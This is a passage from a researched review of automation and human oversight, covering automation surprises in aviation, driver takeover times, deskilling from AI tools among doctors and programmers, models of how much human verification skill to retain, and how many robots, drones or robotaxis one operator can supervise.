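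Displays can cause similar trouble. Endsley describes the approach to Cali, Colombia, in 1995, when the crew of a Boeing 757 entered "R" into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. "R" meant Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, in the computer's database, and the aircraft turned left towards it. The crew took over a minute to notice they were off course, and several more to work out why. They corrected the turn but went on descending, and the aircraft hit a mountain. The display showed them a clear line to the next point on the route but not the terrain below.

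Randall Mumaw's *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human factors specialists should focus on what automation displays show a crew, because accidents also happen when the automation works as designed.

### More automation, worse failures?

Each of these mechanisms suggests that people will cope worse with a failure if the machine was doing more of the work. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested this in 2014 by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it took over a later stage of the task or did more within a stage. They called the expected pattern the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls further.

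Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. Tau is +1 if a measure always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if there is no consistent pattern.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
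| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and a lighter workload, but with poorer situation awareness and poorer performance after a failure. The gain in routine performance was the clearest result. Of the 11 experiments on situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no difference and two found a gain. Of the 12 on workload, six found a lighter load, four no difference and two a heavier one.

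The harm looked greatest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that included this shift, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. Onnasch and her colleagues concluded that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing what to do. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment that fits this advice. A computer found and identified targets, and the pilot decided whether to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation.

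The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it appears, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and Onnasch and Manzey were among the researchers on both. Rank correlations also don't measure the size of the harm. A tau of −1 could mean that each step up in automation slowed people by half a second or by half a minute.

A later experiment at the University of Western Australia, published in 2025, complicates the advice further. It gave 192 people a simulated air traffic task in which one kind of automation highlighted aircraft that were getting too close and another resolved the conflicts. The automation failed once. The rate of missing the failure was 42 percentage points higher among people who had only the highlighting, and so still chose every action themselves, than among people whose automation resolved the conflicts. Those with only the highlighting had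 apparently been relying on it to show them where to look, so being able to choose the action did not help them when they missed the problem.

### The power plant dispute

Most of the 18 experiments used students and simple tasks, and only three used experts. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear power plant crews in a full simulator. Eight crews of three worked with a computerised system that carried out varying amounts of an operating procedure. In each scenario, a valve in the pressure relief system stuck open, and the crew had to deal with it while handling other problems. More automation did not reduce the crews' workload or make them worse at dealing with the valve, and their measured situation awareness rose.

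Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections:

- The valve failed, not the automation that was helping the crew.
- The awareness test asked operators which readings had been important, not what the readings were at the time.
- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.
- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference.
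- The experiment didn't measure routine performance.

The objection about awareness is serious. An experienced operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, so the rise in awareness scores is not good evidence that crews followed events better. The objection about the valve is weaker, because real automation often goes wrong when a sensor is faulty or a part breaks elsewhere in the plant, and the operator has to cope either way. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), in which Skraaning and Jamieson review three aviation cases, makes this argument at length.

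Endsley replied to them in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in 2024. She accepted that the stuck valve was a fair test but agreed with the other four objections, and added that the crews would have expected trouble after the first scenario and had no competing tasks. She also cited a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, 58% of which she judged to involve out-of-the-loop or awareness problems. The list shows that experts can have these problems, but it can't show that more automation makes them more frequent, because it leaves out flights on which a crew noticed a fault and dealt with it.

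Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the crews did have competing problems to manage, and that they varied substantially in whether they found the solution to the stuck valve and when they applied it. They had also added data from two more scenarios to address the complaint about the amount of data, and still found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or performance (p = 0.70). This makes a large effect in their simulator unlikely, though a small one is still possible.

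Part of the disagreement is about what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning treat it as a general rule, so not finding it in realistic work counts as evidence against it. Endsley treats it as a higher chance of trouble, which also depends on training, displays and competing tasks. Her version is more believable, but to use it a designer needs some idea of how much each condition matters, and the 18 experiments don't provide that.

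The laboratory evidence is good enough to conclude that people often cope worse when automation they have relied on suddenly stops, especially if they had other tasks. The mechanisms behind this are also well supported. The evidence does not show that every increase in automation makes experts worse at handling failures, or that automation is safe up to the point where it chooses actions. Wickens and colleagues say the question is still open for complex workplaces.

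In *GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale*, Pak (2026) raises the same doubt about generative AI, arguing that researchers established effects like this one only in trained operators working in narrow domains. "Trained" overstates their preparation, since most of the participants were students who had practised a task briefly. But unlike many chatbot users, they knew which task the machine was doing and what a failure would look like.

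### Hands on the wheel, eyes on the road

The most detailed measurements of how long people need to take back control from an automated system come from driving. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself, then sounds an alert for the driver to take over. The takeover time runs from the alert until the driver steers, brakes or switches the system off. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 such studies in 2019 and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, though the averages in individual studies ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet and were quicker if the situation was urgent.

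A driver who grabs the wheel may still not know what is happening, so Tobias Vogelpohl and colleagues timed each step of taking back control separately in a 2018 study for German insurers. The table shows how long it took for 90% of distracted drivers to complete each step, and how far a car travels in that time at 70 mph.

| Step | Time after the alert | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 s | 94–125 m |
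| Hands on the wheel, feet on the pedals | 6–7 s | 188–219 m |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 s | 219–250 m |
| First look at the mirror and speedometer | 12–15 s | 376–469 m |

For several seconds, then, many of these drivers were steering a car without having checked its speed or what was behind it. Understanding the traffic takes longer than a glance at the mirror. When Zhenji Lu and colleagues showed people short videos of traffic in 2017 and asked them to reconstruct the scene, people needed roughly 7 to 12 seconds to place the other cars well, and longer to judge their relative speeds. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that steering was slow to recover too, taking 35 to 40 seconds to settle after drivers took over.

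An average takeover time is therefore a poor guide to how much warning a car should give, because safety depends on the slow drivers rather than the typical one. The measurement also usually ends when the driver moves the controls. All of these drivers also had an alert. If the software fails to see a stopped lorry, the driver also has to notice the failure, and how long that takes depends on whether they were watching.

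Drivers may also misjudge how ready they are to take over. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, describes a Macquarie University study in which people using automated driving recognised hazards more slowly than people driving manually. They also overestimated their awareness and their readiness to respond, so their answers would be unreliable if they had to confirm they were ready before the car handed over control.

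Automation does not have this effect on every driver. In a review, de Winter, Happee, Martens and Stanton (2014) found that drivers can be more aware of the road with automation than without it if they are motivated or instructed to watch the road instead of taking up other tasks. The evidence on partial automation, which the driver must supervise throughout, is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that earlier studies had conflicting results on workload and on how often drivers look away from the road.

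### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, on autopilot, with 228 people on board. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without consistent speed readings, the autopilot disconnected, as designed, and the flight controls changed to a mode that no longer prevented a stall.

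An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. Pilots usually recover by lowering the nose. The 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs what followed.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 second | A co-pilot takes the controls, and soon pulls the nose up |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning, which had sounded briefly before, starts to sound continuously |
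| About 65 seconds | The aircraft reaches its highest point, about 38,000 feet |
| About 97 seconds | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| About 100 seconds | The stall warning stops, though the aircraft is still stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

An alarm sounded when the autopilot disconnected, and one of the crew had the controls a second later, which was an excellent takeover by the standards of the driving experiments. Drifting attention and complacency therefore explain little of what went wrong. The speed readings were correct again within about a minute, but the BEA found that the crew never understood they were in a stall and never tried to recover from it.

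Their instruments made this harder. The stall warning depended on sensors whose readings the computers rejected as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped as the stall deepened. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the speed rose enough for the warning to start again, so the correct action seemed to bring the stall back. The cockpit had no display of the angle at which the wings met the air. The flight director, a pair of bars that shows the pilot where to point the aircraft, disappeared and reappeared several times. The BEA thought the flight director's commands might have encouraged the co-pilot to keep the nose up.

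The accident supports the distinction Endsley and Kiris found between seeing facts and understanding them, but it can't show that hours on autopilot caused the misunderstanding. The BEA also pointed to the crew's surprise, their poor coordination and the flight director's misleading commands. Other crews flying similar aircraft on autopilot had also lost their speed readings in cruise, and in most of the incidents the BEA studied they had stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude. The BEA found that neither co-pilot on Flight 447 had received high-altitude training in handling unreliable airspeed or flying the aircraft by hand.

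## Which skills fade when a machine does the work?

The crew of Flight 447 had to fly by hand at an altitude where airline pilots almost always use the autopilot. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem in chemical plants and other process industries. Designers automate everything they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually includes the emergencies. But operators used to get practice for those emergencies by doing the routine work that the machine now does.

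Bainbridge starts with manual skill, which fades without use. Experienced operators move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while novices overcorrect and make the output swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent years watching an automated plant may lose the feel for how much to adjust, and when, and control it like a novice. They may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own last correction. Because they take over only when something is wrong, they need more skill than in normal running.

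Knowledge of the process fades too. People recall best what they use often, and they come to understand a plant by trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, experience their successors would not have. Checking the computer's decisions is even harder, because the company installed it to decide faster or better than the operator who must check them. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

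Her argument covers three different losses:

- **Deskilling:** a person had a skill and it declined.
- **Failure to learn:** a person never acquired the skill, because a machine was already doing the work.
- **Loss of judgement:** a person can no longer tell whether the machine is right.

Deskilling, failure to learn and loss of judgement each require different evidence. To show deskilling, researchers have to know how skilled people were before they used the machine. To show a failure to learn, they have to compare learners who had the machine with learners who didn't. To show a loss of judgement, they have to test people on cases the machine gets wrong. The remedies also differ, since a refresher course can restore a faded skill, but someone who never learned the skill has to be taught it from the start.

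### Pilots

In 2014 Stephen Casner and three colleagues tested pilots' hand-flying skills separately from the thinking that flying requires. They had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator through routine and unusual situations with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument-scanning skills were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these mental tasks.

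An airline that thinks of manual flying as only handling the controls may therefore spend its training time on the skill that holds up best. But Casner's team tested only 16 pilots and had no scores from earlier in their careers, so they could tell which skills were weak but not how much those skills had declined.

Manual control skills can fade too. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2016 study in which Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total experience or time since flight school did. A captain with thousands of hours may therefore need practice as much as a newer pilot does.

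### Doctors

The best-known evidence from medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The software was on or off depending on the date, so the same 19 doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared about three months before the software was introduced with about three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction.

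| Period | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the software, the adenoma detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

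Deskilling alone does not easily explain the last row. If the doctors had only become worse at working unaided, they should have found at least as many adenomas with the software as they had before it was introduced. Their rate was lower, though the difference could be due to chance. Something else may have reduced detection both with and without the software. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, so the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues list this as a possible confounder. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest at the start, which would also happen if those initial rates had been high partly by luck.

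Disuse is unlikely to explain whatever part of the fall was real. These doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience and still did nearly half of their examinations without the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software's help become less motivated and focused without it. That would be a change in habit, which may reverse more quickly than a loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

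In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | During | After |
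|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors' unaided work got worse while they were still using the software on other days.

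The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without the software did not decline. Lasting deskilling from a few months of using polyp-detection software therefore looks unlikely, but none of these studies tested doctors who had used it in every examination for years.

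### Programmers

The best evidence on programmers concerns failure to learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI that covered the ideas behind the library, reading its code and finding errors.

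The people with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation. (Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is 15%.) The group with AI was not significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the people without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the people with AI by how they used it.

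| Use of AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

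This table is a poor basis for advice because people chose their own approach, and those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn from the start. The 86% comes from two people. The quiz came straight after the task, so it measured what people learned in half an hour, not what they would learn over months in a job.

Later experiments with different designs had similar results. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game, some with an agent that edited their code directly and others with a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets. The students with the agent finished faster and more accurately but scored much lower on questions about their own code. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026), 55 students wrote short programs in C. Those with ChatGPT scored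 89% on the programs, against 69% for those with ordinary web search, but remembered less about them two days later (39% against 52%). Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the students with ChatGPT had learned less to begin with.

Programmers give mixed accounts of how AI affects their skills. Most of the 13 junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) thought they learned less deeply with AI. In a survey of 331 Microsoft developers for *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), 37% described taking on work that had been beyond them, and some described learning new skills. Both groups could be right, since a person can do more kinds of work while understanding each less. But people judge their own learning poorly, so the experiments deserve more weight.

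### When AI helps people learn

Some experiments have found that AI improves what people can do without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several. Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise empathic communication while an AI system assessed and guided them, and their skill improved by almost one standard deviation. Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 people an AI assistant and then tested everyone without it. Those who had used the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the others, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had it.

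The most widely cited negative result is less certain than it first appears. Bastani and colleagues gave GPT-4 to about a thousand high-school mathematics students, who did 48% better on practice problems and then 17% worse than other students on an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and caused no detectable harm. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*. The versions had been assigned to whole classrooms rather than individual students, and there were only 44 classrooms. With methods suited to so few classrooms, the fall in exam scores was no longer statistically significant, while the gains in practice remained.

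Fan concludes that the results tend to vary with who does the thinking, but that researchers have not proved this is the cause. They have randomly assigned people to different tools, but not to different ways of thinking while using them. A causal link is still the most plausible explanation, because it fits the programming results and explains why the AI system in Kumar's experiment, which left the practice to the person, did no harm.

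### Learning the machine's mistakes

People can also learn a machine's errors and repeat them when they work without it. In an experiment by Vicente and colleagues, described by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, people in medical training classified cases with advice from an AI system that was usually right but consistently wrong about one kind of case. When they then worked without the advice, they made errors on that kind of case 26% of the time, compared with 1% for people who had never had it. On the other cases, they were very slightly more accurate than the people who had never had the advice.

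An average score would hide most of this damage. The trainees had adopted the system's error and could no longer catch it, but they had not become worse at the task in general. A refresher course graded against the same system's answers would make the problem worse. The experiment used a consistent, planted error, and real systems may err less predictably, which would make their errors harder to absorb.

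### How fast skills fade, and what practice keeps them

In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined the results of 53 articles on how well people retain skills they do not use. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations on average, so a typical person performed worse than about 92% of people had just after training. People lost skill faster at mental tasks than at physical ones, and faster at tasks that demand accuracy than at those that demand speed, which fits what Casner found in pilots. Most of this research concerned people who had recently learned a skill and then stopped using it, so a doctor with 28 years' practice would probably lose it more slowly.

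In a 2019 trial, Anderson and colleagues assigned health workers to practise cardiopulmonary resuscitation at different intervals for a year. At the end, 58% of those who practised monthly performed it excellently, compared with 26% of those who practised every three months and 15% of those who practised once. These figures apply to one physical procedure and would not transfer to flying or reading code. No general practice schedule exists, because the right interval depends on the task, the quality of the original training and how good the person needs to be.

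Regulators have set schedules anyway. Gan and Gan summarise the American ones:

- An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type in the past 90 days. A pilot can satisfy this while flying by hand for only a few minutes of each flight.
- A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each quarter. One who falls short must do 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take a yearly operating test and practise certain emergencies every year, on a simulator if necessary.

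In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often in normal service, after an increase in handling errors. It did not require this, and three years later government auditors found that the agency was not well placed to determine how often pilots did so. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings, the problem that began the Flight 447 accident.

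Bainbridge had suggested both remedies: a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, a simulator. A crude simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general ways of working out problems instead of set responses. She also pointed out that it is odd to train operators to follow procedures and then rely on them to handle situations the procedures don't cover.

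### The verification capacity model

Gan and Gan ask how much human skill an organisation should keep for the day its automated checker stops working. By "verification capacity" they mean people's ability to detect a particular kind of error without the checker. Their model uses signal detection theory, which also gives the threshold for deciding whether a flickering gauge is worth acting on. It measures the ability to tell errors from sound work by a number called d′ ("d-prime"):

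d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound work wrongly flagged)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A person who guesses has a d′ of zero. If the sources of evidence are independent, their squares add up:

d′² = basic evidence + human skill + automated checker

In one of Gan and Gan's invented examples, the three values are 0.25, 2.46 and 6.25. They add up to 8.96, which gives a d′ of about 3, and the organisation catches 91% of errors while wrongly flagging 5% of sound work. If the checker fails, the total falls to 2.71 and the organisation catches only 50% of errors.

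The organisation in the model chooses how much practice and training to pay for, weighing their cost against the harm from missed errors. Skill that people don't renew declines by a fixed share each period. The better the checker is, the less an extra unit of human skill adds while the checker works, so the organisation pays for less practice and training. The table compares three organisations that differ only in how good their checker is.

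| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught, checker working | Errors caught when it first fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% |

In this model, managers foresee the loss of skill and bear the full consequences of every error, yet they still do better by letting the skill fade. The organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors overall, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest, even though the checker is out of action a fifth of the time. During those outages, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0% for the one with the weakest.

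A promise to retrain people after the checker fails doesn't solve this, because training takes time. If no new help arrives during the gap, an organisation needs this much skill at the start:

starting skill = required skill ÷ (share kept each period)^(periods before training helps − 1)

If 10% of the skill fades each period and new training takes four periods to help, the organisation must start with about 1.37 times the skill it needs (1 ÷ 0.9³).

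Gan and Gan recommend that an organisation first specify which errors it must catch and how reliably. It should then test staff without the checker, on new cases that include planted errors, and count false alarms as well as misses. Repeating the tests shows how fast the skill fades. They also suggest adapting the reactor rules to require a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and supervision for anyone who falls below the minimum. An organisation could also hold back work during a failure, keep a second checker, or accept more false alarms. In the example with the best checker, wrongly flagging 20% of sound work instead of 5% raises the share of errors caught from 21.5% to 50.6%.

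Gan and Gan chose the numbers behind the percentages in the table, so the percentages illustrate a mechanism and do not predict what would happen in a real organisation. They also assume that someone notices the failure, that nobody times their errors to coincide with it, and that people and the checker make independent errors. Vicente's trainees had learned to repeat the machine's error, and for people like them the model would overstate how much is left. Gan and Gan accept that neither the colonoscopy study nor the aviation studies show the mechanism at work, and they propose a trial in which teams would receive a checker in random order. Their tests would need more than 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, because at that size the uncertainty in a score is about twice the loss they would expect in one period.

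The argument for holding a reserve is stronger than the argument about how a reserve disappears, because the first requires only that skill fades and training takes time. There is good evidence for both.

### Which skills are worth keeping?

People can lose many skills without harm. Few engineers can use a slide rule, but if a calculator breaks they pick up another. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues add that when a person does worse without a tool, the cause may be the missing tool rather than a loss of ability. Practice also takes time that a doctor or programmer could spend on something more useful.

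A reasonable test of whether to keep teaching a skill is whether anyone would need it if the machine failed. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have replaced it. The academy brought it back in 2015, partly because of growing concern that an enemy could jam the satellites' signals.

Bainbridge's discussion of shutdowns helps show when people need to be able to take over. If a process can be stopped cheaply and safely, the machine can stop it and nobody needs to take over. If a failure does its damage within seconds, even a skilled person can't help, so the response has to be automatic. Human skill matters most when the process can't simply stop but there is time to act, as with an aircraft in cruise. Not everyone needs the skill, and a plant might keep a few experts on call. But they need practice too. Bainbridge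 warned that a supervisor who never practises is no better able to take over than the operator who called.

"Failed" has to include failures that nobody announces. When a machine stops, people know to get help, but when it keeps producing wrong answers, someone has to know enough to notice. By this test, remembering the exact syntax of a programming language is hardly worth protecting, because a programmer can look it up or ask a different AI system. Reading code and finding errors in it are worth protecting wherever people remain responsible for what the code does. These skills may be hard to train separately, though. The programmers without AI in Shen and Tamkin's experiment seem to have become better at finding errors by writing code themselves and making mistakes.

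## How many systems can one person supervise?

Even an operator who has kept the necessary skills can deal with only one problem at a time. Companies want each operator to cover many machines, since automation saves little labour if every machine has its own supervisor. How many machines one person can cover depends on how often they need attention, for how long, and whether several need it at once.

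### Neglect time and interaction time

Robotics researchers use the term *fan-out* for the number of robots one person can run at once. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* derives fan-out from two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can be left alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long a person needs to get it working properly again, including time spent understanding the situation and deciding what to do.

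They imagine a simple robot that travels in whatever direction the user sets and stops when it meets a tree or a rock. Its neglect time is the journey between stops, and its interaction time is what the user spends choosing the next direction. The robot takes up this share of the user's time:

share of attention = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

Fan-out is 1 divided by that share, which simplifies to

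fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a robot runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, it takes up a tenth of a person's time, so one person can supervise ten. The "plus one" is the robot the person is helping while the other nine are running.

A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A robot that can follow elaborate instructions may run alone for longer, but if the instructions take too long to write, one person can supervise fewer robots.

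### What the formula leaves out

One person can run ten robots in this example only if the robots need help in strict rotation, one each minute. In practice, two will stop at the same time, and one will have to wait. The operator may also not notice immediately that a robot has stopped, and must then work out where it is and what it was doing.

Mary "Missy" Cummings and Paul Mitchell added these delays to the formula in a 2008 study of drones:

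fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time here includes time in the queue, time the operator spends reorienting after switching drones, and time when a drone needs help but the operator has lost track of it. If these delays add one minute in the example above, fan-out falls from 10 to 5.5. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulations, the delays cut the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67%, and loss of situation awareness was the main cause. The reduction was still 36% in a highly automated system that needed the operator only for exceptions.

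Neglect time also depends partly on the person, because people who don't trust a robot step in before they need to. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the person's estimate becomes less accurate. The two most common older formulas both overestimated fan-out in the study.

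### What happens as the number grows

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with simulated robots. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work that puts the limit at 8 to 12. Real systems range from two or three people per robot to one person for 12 to 16 robots, so no single number applies to all.

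Automated systems usually perform somewhat worse when they share one person's attention. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided simulated robots through 20 cluttered scenes. Guiding the robots one at a time could take the person up to 100 minutes, and guiding four at once could take up to 25. But with four at once, the robots took slightly longer to plan their movements and succeeded less often.

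Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, asked six experienced drone pilots to supervise simulated drones inspecting five buildings. The pilots wore a headset showing a miniature model of the site. The drones flew themselves, but the pilots had to deal with problems such as lost GPS signals, and could redirect a drone or fly it by hand. Each pilot supervised a seven-minute mission with each fleet size, and the researchers paused it three times to ask the pilot what was happening. The fleet totals in the table are the per-drone averages multiplied by the number of drones.

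| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (0–1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (0–1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered by the fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |
| Workload, as pilots rated it (1–10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

The fleet's output kept rising up to 15 drones, but the pilots' awareness of which drones were in trouble had already dropped sharply at ten. A manager who looked only at output would have missed that drop. The pilots may not be the only reason output per drone was lower with 15, because the fleet had covered about 90% of the 532 points and was running out of work, which Olsen and Goodrich call task saturation.

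With five drones, the pilots had time to improve the routes, but with 15 they mostly responded to alerts. One said five would be comfortable in the real world, ten would be "pushing it", and 15 was only for a simulator. Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise five to ten drones and stay aware of the situation. Ten looks optimistic given the drop in awareness, but six pilots with widely varying scores are too few to establish a limit.

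### Requests as a queue

A robotaxi company doesn't usually assign particular cars to each operator. Its cars send requests to a pool of agents, so the company needs to know whether the pool can keep up:

agents occupied = requests per hour × hours per request

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for its 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Waymo does not publish how often its vehicles request help, so the rates in this table are assumptions. The table also assumes that each request takes an agent 30 seconds and that every vehicle is on the road.

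| Assumed requests per vehicle per hour | Requests per hour | Agents occupied | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 25 | 36% |
| 2 | 6,000 | 50 | 71% |
| 6 | 18,000 | 150 | 214% |

If each car sends six requests an hour, 18,000 requests arrive each hour and the agents can answer only 8,400. The queue grows by 9,600 an hour for as long as requests keep arriving at that rate. In a real fleet, a car that stops to wait sends no new requests, so the queue would level off. By then, about half the fleet would be standing still, and each request would take about 11 minutes to reach an agent. The same arithmetic applies to a person who approves requests from several AI agents.

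The actual load on an ordinary day is probably much lighter. Not all 3,000 vehicles are on the road at once, and Waymo told Senator Markey in its letter that an interaction typically lasts only seconds. The cars also resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. But agents can take only the kinds of request they are certified for, so the 70 are not fully interchangeable.

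The senator had asked the companies for their request rates and the number of vehicles per operator, but none gave a ratio. Aurora (2026) replied only that the frequency of requests "varies", and Waymo withheld both figures as confidential business information. Waymo's staffing figures are also becoming outdated, because The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that the company was deploying cars to 15 US cities.

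A large pool copes well with requests that arrive independently. The next table gives the average wait according to standard queueing theory, if requests arrive at random and vary in length around an average of 30 seconds.

| Share of time agents are busy | One agent working alone | Pool of 70 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds | Almost none |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes | About 1 second |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes | About 5 seconds |
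| 99% | 49.5 minutes | About 40 seconds |

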